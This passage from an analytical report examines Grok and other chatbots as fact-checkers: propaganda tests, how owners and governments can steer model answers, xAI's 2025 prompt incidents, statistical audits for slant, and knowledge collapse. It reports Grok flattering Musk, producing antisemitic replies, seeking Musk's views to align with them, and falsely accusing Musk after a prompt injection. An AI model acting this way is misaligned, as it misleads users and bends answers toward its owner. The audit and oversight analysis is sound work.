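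Outsiders have an extra way to influence Grok because it can search public posts on X. A planted post may mislead Grok without affecting a model that doesn't search X, so in this case a second model could offer real protection. When most people use the same default model, a propagandist can also test material on the model the audience will ask.

### How chatbots handled foreign propaganda

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access, including Grok, and four search engines on 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. They asked each system two questions about each claim, one neutral and one that assumed the claim was true.

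On average, the six chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected the premise when researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery. Russia had shelled it, and pro-Kremlin outlets had blamed Ukraine.

The chatbots also left false claims unchallenged less often than the search engines did, although the scoring favored the search engines. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one link that didn't was enough to pass, whether or not a user would have clicked on it.

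The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's debunked most of the claims, Bing's failed to debunk most of those they covered, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. This is worrying because far more people see these summaries than Grok's fact-checks. Google disputed the method, saying that many of the responses counted as failures gave useful context and links, and that few people ask such questions.

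The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them. Their advantage therefore probably came from how they used sources rather than from finding better ones. When the researchers asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, for example, ChatGPT warned that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media. But Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones, so bad sources may still have done some harm.

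Other results suggest caution. NewsGuard had written fact-checks of all 15 claims, and models do best when reliable answers are already available. The questions were all in English, but research in *Nature*, cited by NPR, found that models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese. Even if only one answer in four fails to debunk a false claim, a propagandist can still benefit by spreading many claims and promoting those that aren't debunked.

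A wider choice of models helps only if the additional models are good. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24 percent of the time, close to the rate in NPR's test. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53 percent of the time, mainly because they often declined to discuss topics that Beijing considers sensitive. A platform that used one of them for a second opinion on China would often get no answer.

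### Repairs

The company behind an AI model can change it for all users within hours. Farmers in 1970 could not replace the corn already growing in their fields and had to wait for the next season's seed. Windows users in 2003 could repair their computers sooner, but each owner had to install the fix. When Slammer struck that year, Microsoft's patch for the flaw was already six months old.

After NPR shared failed queries from its test with Microsoft, Bing quickly stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had already updated some of its responses. These fixes may be narrow, because removing a summary for one query doesn't remove the misleading pages behind it, which may still affect the answer to a differently worded question. Excluding a whole network of propaganda sites from search would protect against many claims at once, at least until the network opened new sites.

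A company with a large audience can afford to look for such networks, and one discovery protects all its users. Smaller companies might each have to find the same network unless they shared what they learned. But a large audience doesn't guarantee a strong defense, because people can keep using a default model for convenience even when it is easier to mislead than its rivals.

Someone also has to notice the problem before the company can fix it, which is less likely with AI summaries than with Grok's public replies. After the fix, people who ask again may get the right answer, but those who believed the wrong one have little reason to ask.

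## What could the owner or a government do with the model?

A company that owns a platform's default model can change it for every user within hours, whether to fix it or to slant it. In 2025 xAI changed Grok's instructions several times in ways that moved many of its political answers to the right, sometimes after Elon Musk had publicly complained about an answer. Grok still contradicts him often, and no study has shown a consistent slant toward his views in its fact-checks. But users noticed the best-known changes mainly because they were clumsy, and they might miss a subtler one.

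### Five points of control

An owner can change what a model tells people at five points. The times in the table are rough.

| Point of control | How soon a change takes effect | Whom it reaches | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, the text a model learns from | Months, with the next model | Everyone who uses the model, in any product | Almost nothing |
| Fine-tuning, further training that shapes how it answers | Days to weeks | Everyone who uses the model, in any product | The developer's stated aims, if it publishes them |
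| System prompt | Minutes to hours | Everyone who uses that product | The text, if the company publishes it or users extract it |
| Permitted sources | Minutes to hours | Everyone whose question needs a search | The pages an answer cites, but not the ones it leaves out |
| Rules on refusal | Minutes in a prompt, weeks in training | Everyone who asks about the subject | The refusal, but often not the reason |

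The prompt is the quickest of these to change, but it can't fully override what the model learned in training. According to Maginative, Musk wrote in July 2025 that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the trained model that receives the prompt. Musk promised that the next one would be much better.

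Fine-tuning can shape a model's answers on subjects that nobody wrote a rule about. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to follow a document it calls a constitution. The federal appeals court ruling *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) quotes an Anthropic cofounder as saying that this training makes Claude follow principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom. Many people would welcome those principles, but an owner could use the same method to instill others.

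### An owner without a newsroom

A newspaper owner has to work through other people. In October 2024 Jeff Bezos, who owns the *Washington Post*, stopped the paper from endorsing Kamala Harris for president. The *Post*'s reporters revealed his role the same day, and several staff members resigned in protest. To slant the news pages, he would have needed reporters and editors to cooperate on story after story.

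Staff don't always stop an owner from slanting a newspaper. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) cites research that traces media bias partly to owners' choices. But staff resistance makes the slanting slower and harder to hide.

One employee can change every answer a chatbot gives by editing a sentence in its instructions, without needing a reporter to write them. At the early 2026 rate of roughly 8,000 requests a day, a bad instruction left in place for 16 hours could affect about 5,000 fact-checks.

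Employees of AI companies can also act on their consciences. Some at OpenAI and Google filed a brief, in their personal capacities, supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit case. But employees can only object to a change they know about, and a company can edit a prompt without telling more than a few people.

### What happened to Grok in 2025

Four incidents that year drew wide attention. In February, Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users found the line because xAI let them read the prompt. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, describes the block as brief. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that the company removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk had not been involved. He said the employee responsible had come from OpenAI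 and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He rightly argued that the episode showed the value of letting users read the prompt.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim popular on the far right, in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that this went on for a few hours and that one of the questions was about a baseball player's statistics. Another user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, according to SpaceDaily. When someone asked Grok why it was obsessed with the topic, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. Chatbots' explanations of their own behavior are unreliable, but xAI's account partly confirmed this one.

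xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that whoever did it had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. xAI reversed the change, promised more checks and began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Neowin reports that xAI didn't disclose who was responsible. Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had not clarified whether the same change caused this.

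The July incident followed an edit that xAI made openly. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend, the company updated its public instructions to tell Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Then, at about 11 p.m. on July 7, a software update restored some old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* says the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a letter to Musk on a US senator's website, says Grok repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. xAI apologized, removed the old code and published a new prompt.

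The old instructions that xAI blamed included a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that this line did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. Two months after promising openness, the company was still copying its prompts to the public page by hand and had left out important text.

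In November, Grok began to flatter Musk. It rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. The flattery had lasted a couple of days at most when Engadget reported it, and posts were already disappearing from X. Musk said users had manipulated the bot with "adversarial prompting", or questions designed to make it misbehave. However, The Daily Beast points out that many of the questions were open-ended, and his explanation doesn't cover the replies to those. The public evidence doesn't establish whether a new instruction, the training or something else caused them.

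### Changes made on purpose

xAI's ordinary edits tell us more about an owner's power than the accidents do. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that the answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's main concerns.

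The *New York Times* tested the effect of such edits by putting 41 political questions from the research organization NORC to Grok through the API, using system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* gives an example. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June, Grok told an X user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". Under the July 6 prompt, Grok answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. Deaths and incidents are different measures, and a reader who saw only one of these answers would probably not think to ask about the other measure.

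The edits to Grok worked, but imprecisely. By July 11, its answers had moved right on more than half the questions, mostly about government and the economy, and left on about a third, mostly about social issues such as abortion (FlowingData, 2025).

The reporters also tried a version of Grok for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the instructions caused much of the slant. Musk's supporters could reply that chatbots lean left and that xAI was correcting for it. Even if they were right, one company would still be deciding how far to correct the answers for everyone.

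Some of the edits also concerned sources, which matter more for fact-checking than opinions do. Fortune (2025) reports that the July prompt told Grok to assume some media information was biased. A fact-checking bot that discounts the news media has to rely more on other sources, which on X could easily be posts.

A model may also favor its owner without being told to. Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The Decoder reported that nothing in the system prompt told it to do this. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and, because xAI had made it, looked up what the company or Musk had said to align with them. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis.

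### Has Musk captured Grok?

There is substantial evidence that Musk's control of Grok is weak. When Nolan asked about Musk in February 2025, Grok answered that he "amplifies disinformation". Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* says that Grok has often expressed views opposed to his on immigration and transgender issues. Renault and colleagues found that in 2025 Grok was also more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Gizmodo reports that Grok told users xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right, though a model's statements about its own training are unreliable.

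Outsiders can sometimes turn the bot against its owner too. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Grok falsely accused Musk and called for an assassination, then attributed both to a prompt-injection glitch. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model reads.

This is good evidence against total capture, but an owner might care about only a few subjects, such as his companies, a lawsuit or one election. If 1 percent of Grok's fact-checks in early 2026 were about such subjects and all of those fact-checks were slanted, about 4,800 answers would be affected in two months, but the bot's overall record would barely change. A bot that often contradicts its owner may also be more convincing when it agrees with him.

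Two audits from 2026 looked for political slant in Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok. Koch and Posztos compared its biographies of 1,614 US politicians with Wikipedia's. For each sentence, a classifier, a program that sorts text, estimated how likely the author was to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals. An article's lean was the difference between the averages of these two estimates. Politicians who had served in Congress also had a score based on their votes, from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Grokipedia's lean rose about twice as steeply with this score as Wikipedia's did. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia widens the gap between articles about liberals and conservatives rather than favoring a party.

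Grokipedia also tilts to the right in their data. Compared with Wikipedia, it shifts the tone of a politician's biography by an average of 0.067 + 0.227*s*, where *s* is the politician's score and positive numbers mean more conservative. Biographies move left on average only for politicians with scores below about −0.30, and a centrist's biography (*s* = 0) moves right by 0.067. Republican biographies moved right by 0.125 on average, while Democratic ones did not move. Some of this shift may come from Grokipedia describing politicians' positions in more detail, which the classifier can't distinguish from taking their side.

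The audit also tested for favors to Musk's allies. It compared the biographies of 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 with those of 31 Republicans in similar races where it had not. The first group's biographies moved right by 0.172 and the second group's by 0.156, a difference that could easily be chance. The result rules out a large favor, but not an extra shift of up to about 0.07, which is about half the shift other Republicans received.

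*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four AI models to judge articles on members of government. It found that Grokipedia was biased in favor of most politicians, especially those on the economic right, but was less favorable toward those with socially liberal views. Both audits found that Grokipedia treats the right more favorably, but neither can show whether anyone at xAI intended this, and neither tested Grok's replies on X.

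### Pressure from governments

China has the most direct rules. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a second set. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company can't comply by having its model avoid politics altogether. These rules probably help explain why Chinese chatbots so often declined to discuss sensitive topics in NewsGuard's test.

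The United States has used its power as a customer to influence AI models. The White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025), "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. According to ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs, though national security systems can get exceptions. The order is narrower than China's rules. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that it applies to what the government buys and calls for caution about regulating the models companies sell to everyone else.

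How much the order affects the public depends on how companies comply. If a company only writes a separate system prompt for government customers, nothing changes for anyone else, but if it retrains its main model to keep federal contracts, everyone's answers would change. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most "destructive" ideologies in AI, so it isn't neutral about what counts as bias. A later administration could keep the rest of the wording and name a different ideology.

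Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the department excluded Claude from its supply chain. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

The law in question covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the department cited Anthropic's ability to alter Claude's guardrails and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The court's majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the department could not keep using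 old versions forever. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

That describes the owner's power well, and it would apply to any company that keeps retraining its models, including xAI. The judges were considering a risk to the military, but people who rely on a default model depend on its developer in the same way and are far less able to negotiate.

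The ruling also gives the government a way to pressure AI companies. Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same designation. In August, a California court had set aside a separate designation of Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. The D.C. Circuit saw only a disagreement over a contract term. The case was about what the military could do with Claude, so it doesn't show the US government changing what a chatbot tells the public.

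### How to find a slight slant

Users can easily notice a crude change, such as one that makes a bot answer a question about baseball by talking about South Africa. But suppose a bot normally sides with its owner's allies on half of the disputed claims about them, and a new prompt raises that to 53 percent. Each answer would look reasonable on its own, and each user sees only a few, so the change would be hard to detect without statistics on many answers.

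A tester could collect answers from before and after the change and compare the share that favor the allies. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the number of answers needed from each version is roughly

7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²,

where *p* and *q* are the shares before and after.

| Share of answers favoring the allies | Answers needed from each version |
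|---|---|
| Rises from 50% to 70% | About 90 |
| Rises from 50% to 60% | About 380 |
| Rises from 50% to 53% | About 4,300 |
| Rises from 50% to 51% | About 39,000 |

An owner who raised the share by one point a month would be very hard to catch by comparing each month with the last. After ten months, though, a tester who had kept the first month's answers could detect the change by comparing about 380 of them with about 380 new ones. Testing both versions on the same claims also helps. If chance flips 5 percent of verdicts in each direction and the slant flips another 3 percent toward the allies, about 1,100 claims are enough to reveal the slant.

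The test would also need comparison groups. A model's answers about a claim often change because new evidence has come out, so testers should ask other companies' models about the same claims on the same day. They should also include similar claims that don't affect the owner's interests. If Grok's verdicts shifted only on claims about Musk's allies, and other models' verdicts on those claims did not, a slant would be the most likely explanation.

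Standard political questionnaires are a poor basis for such a test. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) ran three of them on six leading models, including all 62 items of the Political Compass Test, and argues that the scores partly reflect how a model adapts to the kind of person it infers is asking. The *Times* test may share this problem, although this adaptation can't easily explain why the answers changed when only the prompt did. A better test would use requests like those people really make, send them from varied accounts on X itself, and keep the questions secret so that the company couldn't prepare for them.

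Testers could use Grok's public replies for much of this, but with AI Overviews or a private assistant they would have to generate every answer themselves. The *Times* could rerun old prompts because it had their text. If an owner trained the slant into the model instead of writing it into the prompt, testers would need access to the earlier model, and companies often retire old models.

Even a good test would show only that the model's answers had shifted, not why. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions looked like the result of an order, but according to xAI nobody had given one. To tell an ordered change from an unintended one, investigators would need the company's records of who changed what, and when.

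## What happens over years if the other sources of checking weaken?

AI answers depend on research that people do and publish elsewhere, and over time they could reduce that research. If people read an AI answer instead of visiting the sites behind it, those sites lose income and volunteers lose their audience. Fewer people then do this research, so later models have less to retrieve and learn from. Researchers have measured the loss of visits well, but the evidence is weaker for each later step.

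| Link in the loop | Evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| People who get an AI answer visit sources less | Measured for Google's AI Overviews, but not for Grok | How far total readership falls |
| Publishers lose income and volunteers lose motivation | Losses partly measured; AI's role plausible | How much of the loss AI caused |
| Models have less new checking to retrieve | Plausible | Whether publishers cut original reporting or something else |
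| Later models get worse by learning from earlier models' text | Measured in small experiments; speculative for commercial models | How much human text developers keep and add |

### Fewer visits

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension hid Google's AI summaries and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. Summaries appeared on about 42 percent of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary links, while those who didn't clicked 0.61. The summaries therefore reduced clicks by 38 percent on those searches, or by about ten for every 100 searches of any kind.

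People who saw summaries didn't search more often to make up for this, and they were no more satisfied with their searches. Links inside the summaries received only about 8 percent of all clicks, according to Agarwal and Sen.

The effect on Wikipedia was smaller. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English articles with their German and French versions. Google introduced the summaries in the United States in May 2024 and later in Germany and France. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by about 5 percent relative to the others, or roughly 100 million a month. Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and many searches showed no summary, so the drop for searches with a summary was probably larger.

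News publishers have lost much more search traffic. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that page views from Google Search fell 34 percent between December 2024 and December 2025, and that chatbots supplied less than 1 percent of referrals. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that the annual decline had reached 40 percent by September 2026.

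Total readership fell less. Average weekly page views dropped 6 percent between 2024 and 2025, which Axios describes as normal for a year with fewer elections. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, report a 30 percent fall in visits to top US news sites between November 2024 and August 2026, but the starting month included a presidential election. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that publishers lost direct visits as well as visits from search after May 2024. Summaries on a search page can't easily explain the loss of direct visits.

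### Less money and fewer volunteers

Some publishers blame AI summaries for severe losses. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) mentions the music site Stereogum, which blamed them for a 70 percent fall in its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D, which closed after its traffic fell 90 percent. These are extreme cases. The same paper cites a survey of premium publishers in which the median year-over-year fall in Google referrals was 10 percent over eight weeks in mid-2025.

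Small publishers seem to be losing the most search traffic. *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that search traffic fell over two years by 60 percent for small publishers, 47 percent for medium ones and 22 percent for large ones. This matters for fact-checking because a small publisher may be the only one covering a town or a specialist subject.

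Volunteer checking on X has also weakened. Indicator reports that 30,000 to 40,000 people a month wrote at least one Community Note in 2024, and that the number mostly fell during 2025. Of those who began writing notes in the first half of 2023, 63 percent were still active six months later, compared with 44 percent of those who began in the second half of 2024.

Retention was already falling before X users could summon Grok in March 2025, so Grok can't have started this decline. A more likely cause is that X displays a smaller share of the notes people write, down from 13.1 percent in March 2024 to 8.2 percent in May 2025. To test whether this discourages authors, the researchers compared people whose first note scored just above the threshold for display with people whose first note scored just below it. Having the note displayed made an author 5 percent more likely to write another. Grok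 could still make the decline worse, since it usually answers before a note appears and volunteers may feel their work is no longer needed. AI-written notes, which X now allows, could have the same effect.

Other volunteer communities have fared differently. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research showing that people asked fewer questions on the programming site Stack Overflow after ChatGPT launched. They also cite a study in which comments on Reddit increased after AI Overviews arrived, perhaps because the summaries often link to Reddit. A platform that displays its sources prominently might therefore help sustain some of them.

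### Less to retrieve and more copied text

Publishers can lose income without doing less fact-checking. Flynn and Fischer report layoffs, but a publisher might cut celebrity news and keep its investigations. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* describes a survey of 280 media leaders in which news executives planned to respond by concentrating on original reporting and video.

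If publishers cut back on checking, the models would probably make more mistakes. In Full Fact's tests, chatbots corrected many of their errors only after the charity published its own article, so without those articles more would presumably have remained.

Models can also retrieve text that other models wrote. Software that detects AI writing wouldn't fully solve this problem. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article without its help. A detector would correctly classify the article as human writing, even though its substance came from the model. Journalists copied each other before AI too, but such articles are now much cheaper to produce.

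AI-written text can affect training too. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained a simple word-prediction program on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained each new version on text written by the one before. After 12 rounds, only 20 percent of the rare words in the original training text remained. When 10 percent of each round's text came fresh from the book, 49 percent remained, and when half did, 86 percent remained. Keeping all the earlier text prevented any loss.

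That last result supports critics of the more alarming predictions. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions of "model collapse" in the research and argues that several of the best-known scenarios are easy to avoid under realistic conditions. Developers can keep human text when they train a new model.

Old text doesn't contain new facts, though. In another of Le's experiments, a small language model learned where 2,000 fictional people lived, and some of them moved between rounds. When 40 percent moved each round and 30 percent of the training text was fresh, versions built on the previous model gave a former city as the current home for 21 percent of people. With entirely fresh text, the figure was at most 3 percent.

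### Who pays to find things out?

Knowledge collapse is the gradual narrowing of the information that people can readily find and use. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models it as a result of individual choices. In the model, the full range of knowledge is a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. People can pay full price to search the whole curve, or pay less for an AI process that mostly returns ideas near the center. The public view is a smoothed curve based on the 100 most recent findings.

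If 100 people each search the full range of ideas, about 32 of their latest findings will lie more than one standard deviation from the center. If 80 of them instead use an AI that returns only ideas within one standard deviation, about six will. Each person's choice to use the AI may be sensible, because someone who finds a rare fact does all the work while everyone else shares the benefit. In the main version of Peterson's model, a 20 percent discount on AI answers leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount does.

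Peterson acknowledges that people can avoid this outcome if they value rare information enough to look for it. Peterson also models the tails as part of the truth, but many unusual claims on X are false, and a fact-checker should steer people away from those. The loss would come from rare claims that are true, such as a local report that contradicts the national coverage.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, add that people often create shared knowledge as a by-product of solving their own problems. Someone who investigates a suspicious flood photo may find the original and post it for others. If they get a verdict from an AI model instead, they have nothing to post. According to the Stone Center's summary of this research, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), society's useful general knowledge could gradually disappear.

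*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) predicts that people will share less of their reasoning where AI is accurate and they only want an answer, but that professional standards, reputation or licensing can keep others contributing. If so, casual users may stop looking up claims and posting links before professional fact-checkers stop their work.

Le calculates how accurate a model would be once people had adjusted to it. A right answer is worth 1, and the effort of finding it yourself subtracts *c*. People who do their own checking are always right, so they gain 1 − *c*. Asking the model takes almost no effort, so people who ask gain *a*, the model's accuracy. When asking gains them more than checking, more people ask and fewer produce fresh information, which lowers *a*. The reverse happens when checking gains them more. The two gains are equal when *a* = 1 − *c*,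 and accuracy settles there.

With *c* = 0.3, the model's accuracy settles at 70 percent, and people are on average no better off than if the model didn't exist. Now let *u* be the share of facts that change between model releases, and *f* the share of training text that comes from people who checked for themselves. The next model's accuracy is (1 − *u*)[*f* + (1 − *f*)*a*]. Setting this equal to *a*, replacing *a* with 1 − *c* and solving gives

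*f* = *u*(1 − *c*) / [*c*(1 − *u*)].

If 5 percent of facts change between releases, about 12 percent of the text must be fresh. The model's accuracy would settle at only 50 percent if newspapers and archives closed and *c* rose to 0.5.

The result is less bleak when some people find checking harder than others. In one of Le's examples, the average gain is 0.84 with the model and 0.70 without it, because the people who find checking hardest benefit from asking the model. If verifying the model's answer takes an effort of only 0.05, and people investigate for themselves only when it is wrong, the average gain rises to 0.93. Most of Grok's answers cite no source, which makes this difficult. Le hasn't tested these predictions on real users, who may not notice when a model becomes less accurate and so may not go back to checking.

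### One model or several, over ten rounds

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tested whether several models would withstand repeated retraining better than one. The researchers divided the same amount of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After training, the copies wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally for the next round. They repeated this cycle ten times and measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

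The best number of models depended on how long the experiment ran. A single model had the best average score over the first two or three rounds, because it had learned from all the original text. Over ten rounds, four models did best, or 16 when the models were larger. Replacing 10 percent of the AI-written text with real text improved the scores but hardly changed the best number of models.

Hodel and West's experiment is some evidence that a default model could look like the right choice for years before its disadvantages appeared. But predicting text well is different from being accurate, and the experiment used far more recycled text than a developer would probably choose. Using more models also meant that each one trained on less of the deteriorating text, but Hodel and West ran further tests and concluded that this couldn't fully explain the benefit of having more models. Their models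 differed because they had learned from separate texts, whereas commercial models learn from much of the same web, so adding more commercial models would probably help less.

### When does one shared adviser help?

Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated 100 researchers trying to solve a problem by making 20 yes-or-no decisions. The value of each decision depended on several others. In each round, a researcher could copy a more successful neighbor, try changing one decision or ask an AI adviser, which covered ten of the 20 decisions. The adviser gave everyone the same recommendation, taken from whoever was doing best at the time. Each version of the simulation ran 1,000 times.

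The shared adviser reduced the variety of approaches by 25 percent on average. It still improved the final results when researchers used it in moderation and the ten decisions it covered were largely separate from the other ten. When the two halves were closely connected, it made little difference at best, and heavy use made the results worse. Researchers with broad expertise often gained at first but ended up with worse solutions than they would have found without the adviser, because they all settled on one approach too early.

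Some fact-checking advice, such as searching for earlier copies of a photo, works almost anywhere. But judging a leaked document may depend on the language, the place and who had access to it, so giving every newsroom the same advice on this could mislead many of them at once.

Giving each researcher a random recommendation from one of the top performers helped only when the problem could be split neatly into separate parts. Personalized advice helped in many more cases, but the simulation based it on which single change would most improve each researcher's work, information that no real fact-checking model has.

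### Are AI answers getting narrower?

The best measurement so far suggests the opposite. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), Wright, Masud and colleagues asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded prompts for each. They split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. Their score is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. A model that made 100 different claims equally often would score 100, and one that repeated a few of them much more than the rest would score lower.

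In most model families, newer versions produced a wider range of claims than older ones. GPT-5 had the widest range, with an average score of 2,621, but the top Google results for the same topics scored 3,110, about 19 percent more. Models had a wider range when they could search the web. Larger models had a narrower range than smaller ones. For five of the eight countries that Wright and colleagues tested, the models' claims about local topics reflected English Wikipedia more than the local-language edition.

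Grok wasn't among the models, and the score counts false claims as well as true ones. The score also describes what a whole population could see, so one person who reads one answer may still learn more than someone who clicks on a single search result.

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, argue that researchers should also track which topics disappear. They compared models' answers to questions about climate solutions before and after the training that turns models into assistants, and found that specialized models can help preserve a broader range of perspectives.

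### Could a shared error become permanent?

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a false belief can become more entrenched as models learn it from people and repeat it to users, whose writing then trains later models. In records of conversations with GPT models, they found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new versions came out. That fits their hypothesis, but the drops could also have happened because the new versions attracted different users or changed what people used them for.

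*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to take part. If AI gradually takes over the work people do in these institutions, people may lose the ability to correct them, even if no AI system tries to seize power. In fact-checking, a society might still suspect that its main model was wrong but no longer have enough reporters, archives and skilled volunteers to prove it.

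A calculation based on one version of Le's model shows how long an error could last. Suppose an AI model repeats the majority view in its training text, which contains nine statements about each fact. Statements copied from earlier models all repeat an old error, and freshly checked ones are all correct. If each statement has a 12 percent chance of being freshly checked, correct statements are the majority in only about one in 500 model releases. At 32 percent, they are the majority in about one in eight releases, and at 50 percent, in half. A moderate fall in fresh checking could therefore make errors last much longer.

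Search makes this less likely, because one good page can correct an answer without retraining, as the Community Note about the Tel Aviv airport video did for many of Grok's replies. Frequent retraining helps too. If developers released models twice as often, about half as many facts would change between releases, and the share of fresh text needed in Le's main example would fall from 12 to 6 percent. The model's accuracy would still settle at 70 percent, because that depends only on how much effort checking takes.

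AI could make investigating easier. A reporter can use a model to translate a local newspaper or search thousands of pages of court records, and a reader can find obscure information that once required a specialist library. If this cut *c* from 0.3 to 0.2, accuracy would settle at 80 percent. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people use AI to investigate more or to avoid investigating.

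People discover some errors when they act on them. If a model gives the wrong date for an election, voters who rely on it will find the polling station closed. But a false account of who started a riot 40 years ago may never cause anyone such a problem, so it could go uncorrected until somebody has a reason and the money to search the records.

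## Does media ownership law offer a way to judge the danger?

Many democracies limit how much of the news one owner can control, even when that owner has broken no competition law. Their reasons for doing so apply well to a default model, and their measures of concentration are useful with some changes. But the rules themselves fit badly, because most of them deal with mergers of newspapers and broadcasters, and a company that builds a popular model into its own platform may never trigger them.

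### Why competition law isn't enough

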